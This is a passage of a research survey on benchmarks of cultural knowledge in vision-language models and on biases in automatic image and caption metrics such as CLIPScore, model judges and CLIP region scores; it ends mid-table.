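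CLIPScore and HPSv2 were nearly useless for predicting what these communities wanted. The Community Scorer did better, although its lead over LLaVAScore was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. As a filter, the Community Scorer let through 20% to 50% of the images the representatives had rated bad and kept 69% to 90% of the good ones. The same model without the extra training let through at least 95% of the bad images.

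Each community had only one rater, so the scorer may have learned that person's taste as well as the community's wishes. Its results were weakest for the blind community, whose rater was not fully consistent when rating images a second time. The researchers had also removed images with deformed bodies before the ratings, so the filter may miss some of the worst images. The experiment shows that a few hundred ratings can improve the selection of finished images, but it did not test whether a few hundred photographs can improve the generator.

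## Questions about local culture put to vision-language models

Like braille notetakers, local dishes, instruments and customs rarely appear in web captions. To test what generative models know about a country's culture, researchers have people from that country write questions about pictures from it.

### The first tests

*CVQA* (Romero, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) contains 10,374 questions from 30 countries in 31 languages. The question writers spoke the local language fluently and knew the local culture. They chose the pictures, preferably from their own photographs so that models would not have seen them in training. They wrote each question in the local language and in English, with one right and three wrong options, and a second person from the same place checked it.

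GPT-4o answered 75.4% of the questions correctly in English and 74.3% in the local languages. LLaVA-1.5, the best open model, scored 49.6% in English and 35.5% in the local languages. Guessing would give 25%. On the Mongolian questions, LLaVA-1.5 scored 40% in English and 27.6% in Mongolian. Only the open models did much worse in the local languages than in English, and Gemini 1.5 Flash did slightly better.

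Awal, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Vision Language Models for Cultural Understanding*, introduced CulturalVQA, with 2,378 questions from 11 countries. They told the writers to make each question easy for people from their own culture and hard for outsiders. Models answered in a few words of English, and GPT-4 compared the answers with those of local people. Some of the results, in percent:

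| Country | GPT-4o | InternVL 1.5 (open) |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 76.4 | 52.5 |
| Canada | 72.0 | 67.5 |
| United States | 66.8 | 71.4 |
| Iran | 57.4 | 30.4 |
| Ethiopia | 56.4 | 26.6 |
| Rwanda | 46.4 | 28.7 |
| Nigeria | 43.3 | 33.9 |

The open model beat GPT-4o on American questions but trailed it by 30 points on Ethiopian ones, so comparing them only on American questions would have hidden most of the difference.

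The low scores for Rwanda and Nigeria are harder to interpret. When Awal and colleagues graded local people's answers against each other, the answers scored only 56% in Rwanda and 62% in Nigeria, but over 80% in Iran. GPT-4o scored about 10 points below local people in Rwanda and more than 20 points below them in Iran. Romero and colleagues warn against comparing countries, because some of their teams wrote simple naming questions and others wrote harder ones.

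### A test for Poland

*Jako Tako or Fluent?* (Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) covers only Poland, which avoids comparisons between countries. Its test, PoVisLE, has 2,366 questions about 1,117 images. More than a quarter of the images come from the annotators' private collections. The topics range from films and cuisine to idioms and regional dialects.

The scoring is strict. A model gets a multiple-choice question right only if it picks the correct answer in every rotation of the options. With four options, random guessing gets all four rotations right 0.4% of the time. Open answers must follow Polish spelling. One answer was marked wrong because it capitalised the Polish name of the Warsaw Uprising, which standard Polish writes in lower case.

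Of 16 models, Qwen3.5-397B did best with 71.45%. The table shows the leading results, in percent:

| Model | Overall | Understanding the image | Art and entertainment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B, with reasoning | 71.5 | 86.6 | 60.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning | 66.8 | 82.1 | 54.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.9 | 78.6 | 57.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.6 | 84.5 | 51.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, without reasoning | 58.3 | 81.9 | 50.7 |
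| Random guessing | 16.8 | 16.8 | 16.8 |

All of these models did much better on general questions about what a picture shows than on Polish art and entertainment. Reasoning before answering raised Qwen's overall score by 13 points. About half of that gain came from multiple-choice questions, so some of it may reflect more consistent answers across the rotations rather than better recall. Later models may score higher. A test that covers only Poland cannot show whether models know less about it than about, say, France.

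### Four reasons for a wrong answer

Suppose a model sees a photograph of a nadaswaram, a long wind instrument from South India, and has to say in which region people play this instrument at weddings. It answers "Morocco". Perhaps it took the nadaswaram for a similar Moroccan instrument, or perhaps it recognised the nadaswaram but did not know where people play it. It may also have misunderstood the question, or picked the most plausible of several options. Researchers can separate these causes by changing one part of the question at a time:

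| Possible cause | Control | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Not recognising the object | Replace the picture with the object's name | The answer becomes right |
| Not knowing the fact | Replace the picture with the object's name | The answer stays wrong |
| Not understanding the language | Keep the picture but change the language or wording | The answer becomes right |
| Choosing a plausible option | Hide the picture or the question but keep the options | The choice stays the same |

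The nadaswaram question comes from Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models*. They tested models on 1,090 cultural concepts from 14 world regions, with and without pictures. Some of their results, in percent:

| Model | Describe the concept, given its name | Answer factual questions, given its name | Name the concept from a picture | Answer factual questions from a picture |
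|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 56.2 | 32.4 | 34.6 | 23.9 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 77.4 | 47.1 | 36.3 | 28.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82.8 | 52.2 | 43.1 | 33.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5 | 67.7 | 44.6 | 40.2 |

GPT-5.2 could describe 90.5% of the concepts but name only 44.6% from a picture. That comparison exaggerates the problem, since producing a rare word is harder than explaining it. The two columns of factual questions offer a fairer comparison, in which GPT-5.2 scored 27.5 points lower when a picture replaced the name. Even this gap may somewhat overstate the problem, because a name like "nadaswaram" is a hint that the answer lies in India.

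Nikandrou and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is accessing knowledge through pictures, not missing knowledge. This fits GPT-5.2 better than the small models. Qwen3-VL 4B got only 32.4% on factual questions even when given the name, and scored only 8.5 points lower with the picture instead, so missing facts were its main problem. Larger models had more factual knowledge but were not much better at recognising things. From the 4B to the 32B version of Qwen3-VL, scores rose by 21 points for describing concepts and by less than two for naming them. The researchers also used GPT-5.2 to write the factual questions and removed those it could answer without the picture or the name, so its scores are not strictly comparable with the others.

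To test the effect of answer options, Kołos and colleagues removed either the question or the image. For Qwen3.5-397B with reasoning, the results on PoVisLE were (in percent):

| Type of question | Complete | Question removed | Image removed | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 65.9 | 56.0 | 29.1 | 0.4 |
| Yes or no | 83.9 | 51.5 | 54.2 | 50.0 |
| Open | 64.5 | 0.0 | 12.1 | 0.0 |

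Without the image, the model did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions and much worse on the others. These scores were low partly because the researchers had rewritten or removed questions that models could answer from the text alone. When the model was given the image but not the question, it still got 56% of the multiple-choice items right. If a picture shows a particular castle and only one option names that castle, the model can answer by recognising the castle, so the item doesn't test anything else the question required.

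Models also did better on *CVQA* when they were shown the answer options. When Romero and colleagues left the options out of the prompt, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy fell from 49.6% to 30%. They still took the model's answer to be whichever of the four options it gave the highest probability, so guessing would have scored 25%.

### The language of the question

*Many Dialects, Many Languages, One Cultural Lens* (Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of language by keeping the pictures fixed and changing only the words. Its dataset, BanglaVerse, has 1,152 pictures about Bengali culture, each with multiple-choice questions and a caption in Bangla, English, Hindi, Urdu and five regional dialects of Bangla. Six models averaged 59.4% in English, 57.4% in Bangla, 54.0% in Hindi and 50.1% in Urdu.

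Dialect made little difference to multiple-choice scores. GPT-4.1-mini scored 61.2% in standard Bangla and averaged 58.9% in the dialects. Its caption scores fell more, from 56 to 41 on a 100-point scale, as judged by another model. But the models had to write these captions in dialect, so the drop reflects their ability to write dialect as well as understand it. A small language model produced the dialect versions of the questions, and some may contain translation errors, although reviewers rated 92.6% of a sample of the dialect and translated texts flawless.

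Accuracy depended far more on a question's subject than on its language. With step-by-step reasoning, it averaged 77% on food, 48% on politics and 36% on media and films. Sayeedi and colleagues infer that missing cultural knowledge is the main problem. That is plausible for the fairly small or older models they tested, but they did not repeat the questions with names in place of pictures. Without that control, a wrong answer about an actor could mean that the model lacks information about the actor, or that it has the information but fails to recognize the face.

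Translating questions into English helps some models and hurts others. On a sample of 465 PoVisLE questions, Qwen3.5-397B with reasoning lost about 7 points when Kołos and colleagues translated the prompts into English or German, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B gained 8 points in English. They suggest that weaker models benefit from a language that is more common in their training data, while stronger ones make better use of the original Polish wording. GPT-5.4 was an exception because it did well in Polish and still improved in English.

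*BLEnD-Vis* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) found that models did worse on questions about everyday culture when the questions were reworded, even within one language. The models also often gave inconsistent answers to the text and picture versions of a question, particularly for regions with less training data.

### Social norms and art criticism

*NORMVIZ* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can judge how people use objects, which takes more than recognising them. It uses 3,272 pairs of pictures from 16 countries. In one pair, a guest at a celebration in Japan gives a plate decorated with four koi in the first picture and three in the second. Four is offensive because the Japanese word for it sounds like the word for death, while three has no special meaning. The model must label the behaviour in each picture as culturally significant, inappropriate or neutral.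 It gets credit only if it labels both pictures correctly, which random guessing would achieve about 11% of the time.

Gemini 3 Flash did best with 25.3%, and GPT-5.2 reached 22.7%. When Yerukola and colleagues gave the models a written description along with each picture, GPT-5.2's score rose to 37.8%. With the description alone, it rose to 45.3%. The model still failed on more than half of the pairs, so interpreting the pictures was only part of the difficulty. The descriptions probably also helped by drawing attention to the detail that matters. They were the prompts used to generate or find the pictures, and a prompt such as "A pair of chopsticks standing upright in a bowl of rice" names that detail directly.

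About 93% of the pictures came from image generators or editing software, because photographs of many norms are hard to find. The few real photographs were the hardest for the three models examined most closely, so the overall scores may overstate how well models would do on everyday pictures.

Art criticism requires even more interpretation. *VULCA-BENCH* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 7,410 expert critiques of artworks from eight traditions, including Chinese, Islamic and Indian art. A critique covers five levels: what is visible, technique, symbolism, history and aesthetic philosophy. For example, a model might identify plum blossoms in a Chinese ink painting but not explain that they stand for resilience.

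In a pilot with five models and 336 artworks from seven of the traditions, Yu and colleagues searched the models' critiques for keywords representing topics an expert might discuss. Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 89% of the topics on the first two levels and 58% on the upper three. Across the five models, coverage fell by 31 to 40 percentage points. Experts also covered less on the upper levels, 70% to 89% compared with at least 93% on the first two, so the drop is not entirely a failure of the models. Keywords are also a crude measure, since a model can use a term like *qiyun* ("spirit resonance") without relating it to the painting. Yu and colleagues advise against ranking models by this score.

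### Editing missing knowledge into a model

Retraining a large model to add one instrument would be wasteful. Knowledge editing tries to change a single item k and leave everything else alone:

new model = E(old model, k), with new(k′) = old(k′) for every other item k′

Nikandrou and colleagues tested this on concepts that three open models had failed to recognise. After teaching a model that one photograph showed a nadaswaram, for example, they checked whether it also recognised a different photograph of one, could answer factual questions about the pictured instrument, and could say what a nadaswaram looks like without a picture. The results for Qwen3-VL 4B, in percent, were:

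| Method | Same photograph | Another photograph | Facts, from the picture | Appearance, without a picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the connector between the image encoder and the language model | 98.5 | 25.1 | 16.0 | 15.7 |
| Retrain the last layer of the language model | 100.0 | 63.4 | 14.1 | 14.0 |
| MEND (a second network predicts the changes) | 92.3 | 85.9 | 12.5 | 12.7 |
| GRACE (a lookup table stores the edits) | 99.5 | 4.6 | 15.0 | 15.7 |
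| WISE (a separate set of parameters stores the edits) | 100.0 | 98.1 | 8.0 | 7.2 |

All five methods taught the model the name for the edited photograph, but only some also worked on another photograph. WISE did this best, but it also changed most of the model's answers to unrelated questions about pictures.

None of the methods connected the new name to other knowledge. The connector processes only pictures, so retraining it cannot change answers to questions that don't include a picture. Its 15.7% in the last column is the unedited model's score, and no other method in the table scored higher. Nikandrou and colleagues suggest that models may do poorly on facts because they work out what a picture shows only in their later layers, after the layers that recall facts.

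Results got worse with repeated edits, dropping sharply after only 50. After a long series of edits that retrained the last layer of Qwen3-VL 4B, the model still correctly named 54% of the most recently edited quarter of the concepts, but only 19% of the earliest quarter. Current editing methods can correct a few names but cannot yet teach a model a culture.

Further training had broader effects. Yerukola and colleagues trained two small Qwen3-VL models on about 64,000 generated pictures with explanations of the norms they showed. The 4B model's score on pairs rose from 14.9% to 27.7%, slightly above Gemini 3 Flash's, and the 8B model's rose from 19.6% to 26.7%. The 4B model gained most in South Asia, Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, but its score for Argentina fell by 11.5 points. The researchers had removed the test's norms from the training data, so the models may have learned as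 much about how to apply the three labels as about particular customs.

### Whether quizzes measure cultural understanding

One objection to comparing countries is that national labels hide differences within a country. Awal and colleagues partly attribute the disagreement among their Nigerian and Rwandan annotators to such differences. Yerukola and colleagues defend country labels as a practical starting point because people in a country share a history and experiences. Country labels are reasonable for finding large gaps. PoVisLE and BanglaVerse partly address the objection by including regional dialects.

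A second objection is that quizzes reward knowledge of trivia. After examining 35 papers, Yadav, Tilton and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cultural Evaluations of Vision-Language Models Have a Lot to Learn from Cultural Theory* that such tests often reduce culture to naming things. For example, *CVQA* pairs a picture of a rice cake from the Philippines with questions about its name and when people usually sell it, but not about who makes it or whether it has religious meaning. *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (2025) similarly objects that existing tests do not check whether models understand how culture shapes people's thoughts and interactions.

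Yadav and colleagues propose that researchers consider five things when designing a test: who decides what an image means, how people make and use the objects in it, what those objects symbolise, how different viewers read the image, and how its meaning changes over time. They did not try out these proposals. Some of their sample questions, such as what colour the main food in a picture is, need no cultural knowledge.

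Testing whether a model can name things is still useful, because a model that cannot recognise a nadaswaram in a photograph is unlikely to be able to explain its role at a wedding and will be a poor judge of generated images of one. The tests of norms and art criticism partly address the objection, but they rely on generated pictures or keyword counts. Kołos and colleagues consider open questions the most informative, but they kept the answers short and the scoring strict because a model used as a grader may have its own cultural biases.

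Yadav and colleagues favour having local people write the questions, but local writers may accept too narrow a range of answers. Poles commonly call socialist-era prefabricated housing *wielka płyta*, and if an annotator accepts only that term, a model that correctly describes the buildings as prefabricated housing could be marked wrong. Kołos and colleagues tried to prevent this by rewording such questions or turning them into multiple choice.

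## Gender errors in a caption score

A model that scores captions may bring its own biases into the scores. Qiu, Dou and colleagues (2023) tested CLIPScore for gender bias in *Gender Biases in Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Image Captioning*. They paired each picture of a man or a woman with two captions that differed only in the word for the person's gender, and counted how often the correct caption scored higher.

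### Two captions that differ in one word

Their dataset, PAO-EvalBias, has 92,049 images covering 88 professions, 52 activities and 39 objects. The researchers searched the web for phrases such as "a woman who is reading", added pictures from two existing datasets, and removed those that did not fit the phrase. Each picture comes with three sentences:

- the reference: "a photo of a woman who is reading"
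- the good caption: "a woman who is reading"
- the bad caption: "a man who is reading"

For each gender G and concept C, such as "reading", they calculated

accuracy(G, C) = share of pictures with score(good caption) > score(bad caption)

A concept counts as biased if CLIPScore's accuracy differs significantly between pictures of men and pictures of women (p < 0.05). "Makeup artist", for example, is woman-biased because CLIPScore was right more often on pictures of women. This could happen if the caption "a woman who is a makeup artist" scores slightly too high with every picture of a makeup artist, which would raise accuracy on pictures of women but cause errors on pictures of men.

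In the paper's opening example, the wrong caption scores 0.75 and the right one 0.72. CLIPScore is 2.5 times the cosine similarity, so the cosines are 0.300 and 0.288, a difference of only 0.012.

CLIPScore also makes mistakes when the changed word has nothing to do with gender. Hessel and colleagues tested it on captions in which one object had been replaced by a similar one, such as a motorcycle by a bicycle, and it scored the true caption higher in 87.2% of cases. Gender errors are a bias when they affect one gender more than the other.

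### How many concepts are biased

CLIPScore was biased on 51.76% of the professions, 61.54% of the activities and 51.28% of the objects. The paper's overall figure of 54.86% is the plain average of these three rates. Chance would make about 5% of the concepts look biased. Unequal numbers of pictures of women and men are unlikely to explain the result either. When Qiu and colleagues left out 15 unbalanced concepts, such as "mechanic" with 40 women and 620 men, the figure was still 50.86%. However, they kept a few other unbalanced ones, such as "police".

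The percentage is the share of concepts with a significant accuracy gap between genders, not the share of mistakes. With 200 pictures of each gender and an accuracy of about 95%, a gap of about four points is already significant and counts as much as a gap of 40 points.

Many of the biased words fit a stereotype. "Miner" and "electrician" are man-biased, while "secretary" and "necklace" are woman-biased. But the woman-biased words also include "surgeon", "soldier", "gun" and "cigar", and "perfume" is man-biased. The paper lists 69 woman-biased words and 32 man-biased ones. Some of these gaps may come from the photographs. If a search for "a woman with a gun" finds mostly posed portraits, while the men in photographs of armed men wear helmets and stand further away, a metric will identify the women more easily.

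In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) found such differences in four other photo collections. A classifier given only a list of the objects in a picture guessed the person's gender correctly 71% to 81% of the time. Blacking out 10% of the objects changed the measured gender bias of one CLIP model by 16.6% on average. They conclude that bias tests on these collections often measure how models respond to objects and backgrounds rather than to gender.

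The objection applies only partly to PAO-EvalBias, which they did not test. Both captions in a pair belong to the same picture, so the background cannot give one a higher score merely by being easy to recognise. It can still matter if CLIP associates the background with one gender. It can also affect the comparison between men and women, because their accuracies come from different pictures. The cause makes little difference to someone who relies on the score, because a correct caption of a male nurse can score lower than a wrong one whether CLIP reacts to his face or to his uniform.

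### Original and corrected captions

The researchers then examined whether CLIPScore could distinguish a captioning program that makes gender errors from one that does not. They used FIBER, a captioning model that named the wrong gender in 6.3% of the PAO-EvalBias pictures. To create a "debiased" version, they simply swapped "man" and "woman" in the captions that were wrong. The scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, were:

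| | Professions | Activities | Objects | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, original captions | 65.3 | 67.4 | 65.4 | 66.2 |
| Average score, corrected captions | 65.4 | 66.8 | 67.8 | 66.2 |
| Original caption scored higher | 54.8% | 55.9% | 39.7% | 53.7% |

The corrected caption scored higher in the remaining 46.3% of cases, with no ties. The comparison therefore seems to cover only captions that the researchers had changed, all of which originally had the wrong gender. On these captions, CLIPScore did slightly worse than chance.

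That is probably worse than its usual performance, because FIBER had already made mistakes on these pictures. Some may not show the person clearly, which could lead CLIP to make the same mistake. But developers most need the metric on pictures that models get wrong.

### Training with CLIPScore as the reward

A developer can also use the score to train the captioning program. Qiu and colleagues had FIBER write five captions for each picture, scored them with CLIPScore, and adjusted the model to make high-scoring captions more likely. On PAO-EvalBias, the average CLIPScore rose from 69.7 to 72.7, but gender errors also rose from 6.3% to 6.8%.

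The increase is small, about one more wrong caption per 200 pictures. The choice of test pictures is unlikely to explain it, since the 95% confidence intervals (6.07–6.52% and 6.58–7.03%) do not overlap. It is less clear that the bias in CLIPScore caused the increase, because the researchers did not train FIBER with a different reward on these pictures. Some of the increase could come from the additional training itself.

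They did compare rewards on COCO, whose photographs come with human captions. One of the rewards was CIDEr, an older metric that measures how many words and phrases a caption shares with the human ones, with more weight on rare words:

| Reward | CLIPScore | CIDEr | Gender errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 75.4 | 128.6 | 1.4% |
| CLIPScore | 77.6 | 130.9 | 1.6% |
| CIDEr | 75.3 | 142.2 | 1.2% |
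| CLIPScore + CIDEr | 76.6 | 143.4 | 1.3% |

The error rates are in the order we would expect if CLIPScore passed on its bias, but the differences are too small to establish that it did. The paper's text describes the rise from 1.4% to 1.6% as significant, but its table does not mark the rise as significant, and the confidence intervals (0.92–1.88% and 1.12–2.08%) mostly overlap. The width of these intervals implies that the test used roughly 2,300 pictures, so the rise amounts to about five captions.

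Training lasted only one pass through the PAO-EvalBias data and three through COCO, so a large effect would have been surprising. In the paper's printed examples, the wrong gender raises the cosine by less than 0.02, and other changes to a caption can easily raise it more. Longer training could have a larger effect, but the paper includes no test of this.

### Adding CIDEr to the score

CIDEr and four other word-overlap metrics showed no bias on any concept in PAO-EvalBias. These metrics compare a caption's words with those of a reference and do not use the picture. If the reference is "a photo of a woman who is a doctor", every word of the caption "a woman who is a doctor" matches, while "a man who is a doctor" has one word that does not. The correct caption therefore always scores higher, for both men and women.

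If the reference were "a doctor at a desk", both captions would share the same words with it, so a simple count of shared words would score them equally. The accuracy formula requires the right caption to score strictly higher, so accuracy would be 0% for both genders. The test would again show no bias, even though the metric could not detect any gender errors.

Qiu and colleagues propose adding CLIPScore and CIDEr together without rescaling either. The sum also had 0% bias. Two of their examples show why:

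| Picture | Caption | CLIPScore | CIDEr | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male nurse | "a man who is a nurse" | 0.67 | 7.00 | 7.67 |
| Male nurse | "a woman who is a nurse" | 0.71 | 3.00 | 3.71 |
| Female chef | "a woman who is a chef" | 0.61 | 7.00 | 7.61 |
| Female chef | "a man who is a chef" | 0.63 | 2.69 | 3.32 |

CLIPScore is higher for the wrong caption in both cases, but the difference in CIDEr is about 100 times the difference in CLIPScore for the nurse and 230 times for the chef. The sum of the two scores therefore depends almost entirely on CIDEr, and it is unbiased here only because CIDEr is unbiased.

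On ordinary captions, the sum of CLIPScore and CIDEr had a rank correlation of 53.8 with expert ratings, compared with 51.5 for CLIPScore alone and 43.9 for CIDEr alone, so including CLIPScore does help. The sum is a reasonable choice where people have written captions that mention gender correctly. But researchers adopted CLIPScore largely because it needs no human captions, and the sum does need them.

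Hessel and colleagues had already proposed RefCLIPScore, a version of CLIPScore that also uses human captions. It is the harmonic mean of CLIPScore and the caption's highest cosine similarity to any of the human captions. It might correct some gender errors, because a human caption about a woman should usually be closer to another caption about a woman than to one about a man, but Qiu and colleagues did not test it.

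### Newer caption metrics

Many newer metrics still rely on CLIP. *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* (2025) lists PAC-S and Polos, which build on CLIP encoders, and FLEUR, which takes its score from the generative model LLaVA. All three are better than CLIPScore at detecting a swapped object. CLIPScore reached 87.2% on this kind of test, while PAC-S reached 89.9% to 91.9%, Polos 93.3% and FLEUR 96.8%. The newer metrics may therefore also make fewer gender errors, but these figures do not measure whether the remaining errors affect men and women equally.

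Charles, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *A Diagnostic Framework for Auditing Reference-Free Vision-Language Metrics*, compared CLIPScore and PAC-S on 5,000 COCO pictures. They added cultural adjectives to captions such as "There is a chair" but did not test gender. The word "African" lowered CLIPScore by 5.5% and PAC-S by 4.8%, while "American" and "European" lowered the scores least. They call this a Western bias. However, a lower score for "an African chair" may be correct if nothing in the picture suggests the chair is African, so this test is less clear-cut than one that uses captions with the wrong gender.

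The most recent evidence on CLIPScore and gender comes from Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026), in *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*. They gave six generative models a few example pictures with captions before each new picture, and varied the gender of the people in the examples. For Phi-3.5-Vision on COCO, the results with eight examples were:

| Examples show | Error rate for men minus error rate for women (points) | CLIPScore | BLEU-4 (word overlap) |
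|---|---|---|---|
| Only men | −1.88 | 32.00 | 35.77 |
| Only women | +2.14 | 31.73 | 36.41 |

CLIPScore barely changed when the gender gap reversed, never varying by more than 0.67 points between experiments across all six models. This is largely because the score is averaged over all captions. Even if each wrong gender lowered a caption's score by 10 points, two more errors per 100 captions would lower the average by only 0.2. BLEU-4, which had no bias on PAO-EvalBias, did not follow the gender gap either. Xiang and colleagues rightly conclude that quality metrics cannot replace a measure of gender bias, so developers who want to know about gender errors have to count them separately.

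### Model judges that grade captions

General vision-language models now grade captions too, and recent studies have found other faults in them. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write captions for 4,500 pictures and grade each other's work, producing about 1.3 million scores. After adjusting for how strict each judge was and how good each model's captions were, they found that all 12 favoured their own captions. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its own captions an average of 0.80, while GPT-4o gave them 0.69. The study did not look at gender, but a model that mistakes a male nurse for a woman when writing a caption may well repeat the mistake when grading one.

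Some judges also depend surprisingly little on the picture. Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, had 26 models grade answers about images, then replaced each image with a black one or an unrelated one. A good judge should lower its score sharply. The table gives the average drop as a share of the largest possible drop:

| Judge | Black image | Unrelated image |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91% | 96% |
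| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 68% | 96% |
| GPT-5.1 | 19% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5% | 16% |

A judge that relies mainly on the text can't reliably detect a wrong gender and may score the more stereotypical caption higher. Newer models may use the picture more, as the best of those tested already did. None of the nine faults in this test concerns the people shown.

The closest evidence on current scoring methods comes from generated images, where Abdel Magid and colleagues found race and gender gaps in both CLIP and VQAScore, which uses a generative model. The fault is therefore probably not limited to the original CLIPScore. But none of these studies repeats the paired-caption test on a newer caption metric or a model judge, so it remains unknown how many concepts would still show bias.

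### Captions without "man" or "woman"

PAO-EvalBias offers only two genders, one of which is always correct, but the best caption often names neither. *BioPro* (2025) reports that annotators marked 3,410 COCO pictures as "unsure gender", for example because the person was partly hidden or facing away. For such a picture, "a person on a bicycle" is more accurate than "a man on a bicycle", and a metric that scores the second caption higher rewards guessing. *BioPro* presents a method for reducing such guesses and uses CLIPScore as one check on caption quality. If CLIPScore is biased, a good correction could lower the score and be mistaken for a loss of quality.

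*A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* examined a sample of generated images in which a model had recognised no one's gender. The people were blurred, distant or covered, or were infants. The label "unclear" therefore mostly reflected how clearly the people could be seen, and images with this label cannot be used as a substitute for images of nonbinary people.

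A proper test would need photographs of people who have stated their gender and the words they want a caption to use. Researchers could then check whether a metric scores captions with those words above captions with "man" or "woman". None of the caption studies described here ran such a test. Adding CIDEr would help only if the human captions used the words those people wanted.

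## Scores for how well generated images depict places and cultures

It is harder to judge whether a generated street looks Nigerian than whether a caption wrongly calls a woman "a man", because Nigerians and outsiders may disagree about the street. Developers still use automatic scores to judge such images, and two large studies have compared these scores with people's judgments.

### Recognising an object and recognising a region

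For *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (2024), Hall, Bell and colleagues collected over 65,000 image annotations from people in Africa, Europe and Southeast Asia. The images showed six things found in all three regions: bags, cars, cooking pots, dogs, plates of food and storefronts. Some were real photographs from the GeoDE dataset, and two image generators made the rest from prompts such as "car" or "car in Africa". In one task, a person from each region said whether an image showed the object, then chose the regions where similar objects and backgrounds could be found.

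The researchers compared these answers with CLIP's similarity between the picture and the object's name, and between the picture and the region's name. The object score worked well. Above a similarity of 0.21, the real photographs and one generator's images almost always showed the object. The other generator's images needed a threshold of 0.25 because they often left the object out. The score was equally informative for annotators in all three regions. A fixed threshold could still be unfair to poor homes, because photographs from them tend to get lower similarities even when the label is right.

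The region score was unreliable. It could be 2 to 5 points (presumably hundredths of a cosine) higher for generated images of Africa and Southeast Asia than for real photographs or generated images of Europe. Many of the high-scoring images showed rudimentary buildings and roads, simple tools or bright colours that were rare in the real photographs. A stereotyped image could therefore score higher than a real photograph of the region.

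CLIP's scores for region names probably favor stereotyped pictures because of how people write captions. A caption with the word "car" usually accompanies a picture of a car. But someone who photographs a car in Lagos has little reason to write "Africa" in the caption, so CLIP probably learns that word mostly from pictures chosen to look African. Suppose a generator makes two pictures for "car in Africa", one of a silver hatchback outside a supermarket and one of a rusty pickup on a dirt road. Both show a car, so their scores for "car" should differ little, but the pickup is likely to score higher for "Africa". A program that displays only the highest-scoring picture would then leave out the hatchback.

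Asking more people does not automatically solve this problem, because annotators from outside a region often accepted stereotyped pictures that people from the region rejected, such as rural scenes for Africa. One annotator in Europe recognised African backgrounds partly by houses that "were not developed". People from the region were more willing to accept ordinary things, such as a bag without a traditional pattern. This difference was clear for real photographs but less consistent for generated images. Each picture had only one annotator per region, so a disagreement about a single picture may be personal rather than regional.

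Both generators are now old, but the problem has also appeared with newer ones. Malakouti, Gong and Kovashka (2025), in *Culture in Action*, found that scores for how well an image matches a text tended to be higher for exaggerated images, which people rated as less faithful. Mukherjee and Ghosh (2025), in *Toward Socially Aware Vision-Language Models*, report a related mismatch for stories written about pictures. One small model ranked as the most culturally aligned of five in a CLIP-based comparison, but its stories averaged 3.42 out of 10 in ratings by two people and an AI model, compared with 6.28 for a larger model.

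### Similarity and visual appeal

Feature distances such as FID do not use the name of a region, but they assume that pictures with similar features also look similar to people. Hall and colleagues tested this with 15,300 sets of three pictures, half of them for each generator. Annotators saw a reference picture and chose which of two others showed a more similar object. For each set, the researchers calculated how much further one picture was from the reference than the other:

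difference = |f(reference) − f(farther)|² − |f(reference) − f(closer)|²

Here f turns a picture into features. People chose the closer picture about half the time when the difference was small and almost always when it was large. CLIP and DINOv2, a model trained on images without captions, matched people's choices significantly better than Inceptionv3, the network behind FID. DINOv2 was slightly better than CLIP when the difference was small. The models ranked in the same order for every region shown, wherever the annotators were.

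Hall and colleagues therefore recommend the newer networks for measuring similarity. The result would still depend on which real pictures are used for comparison.

People agreed less about which picture was more appealing than about which was more similar. They tended to prefer new, clean and colourful objects to rusty cars, dull pots and plain bags. A generator trained on these preferences might make a region look richer than it is, while one trained on a region score might make it look poorer.

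### What people expect from a cultural scene

The second study, *CulturalFrames* (Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025), covers social customs instead of single objects. The researchers used an educational website about cultures to write 983 short prompts for scenes in ten countries, and people from each country checked the prompts. Four generators made 3,637 images. Three people from the relevant country rated each image, giving 10,911 ratings.

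The raters judged each image against the details in the prompt and the unstated details it implied. For example, a prompt about a couple exchanging vows at a Hindu wedding does not mention a sacred fire, but people familiar with such weddings expect one. An image scored 1 if it met all expectations, 0.5 if it met them partly and 0 if it did not.

In 44% of ratings, the image scored below 1. Not all of these images were failures, because an image with one missing detail could get 0.5. Raters mentioned only problems with elements stated in the prompt in 50.3% of these lower ratings, only problems with unstated elements in 31.2%, and both in 17.9%. They therefore reported a problem with a stated element in roughly 30% of all ratings and with an unstated one in 22%.

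Raters can check some elements stated in a prompt without cultural knowledge. For a prompt about German friends hugging at a café, raters complained that they could hardly see a hug. Other stated elements require cultural knowledge, as when Polish raters noticed that the food on a platter was not pierogi. About two-thirds of comments from Canada, Poland, Germany and Brazil concerned stated elements, while raters in Japan and Iran mostly criticised elements that the prompt didn't mention. A score that checks only the words of the prompt will therefore miss more of what matters to raters in Japan and Iran.

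### How closely the scores match the ratings

Nayak and colleagues compared the ratings with several automatic scores. The best two were UnifiedReward, a reward model trained on people's ratings and choices, and VIEScore, which asks a model judge (here GPT-4o) for a score and its reasons. The table gives rank correlations:

| Score | Match with the prompt | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| UnifiedReward | 0.31 | 0.28 |
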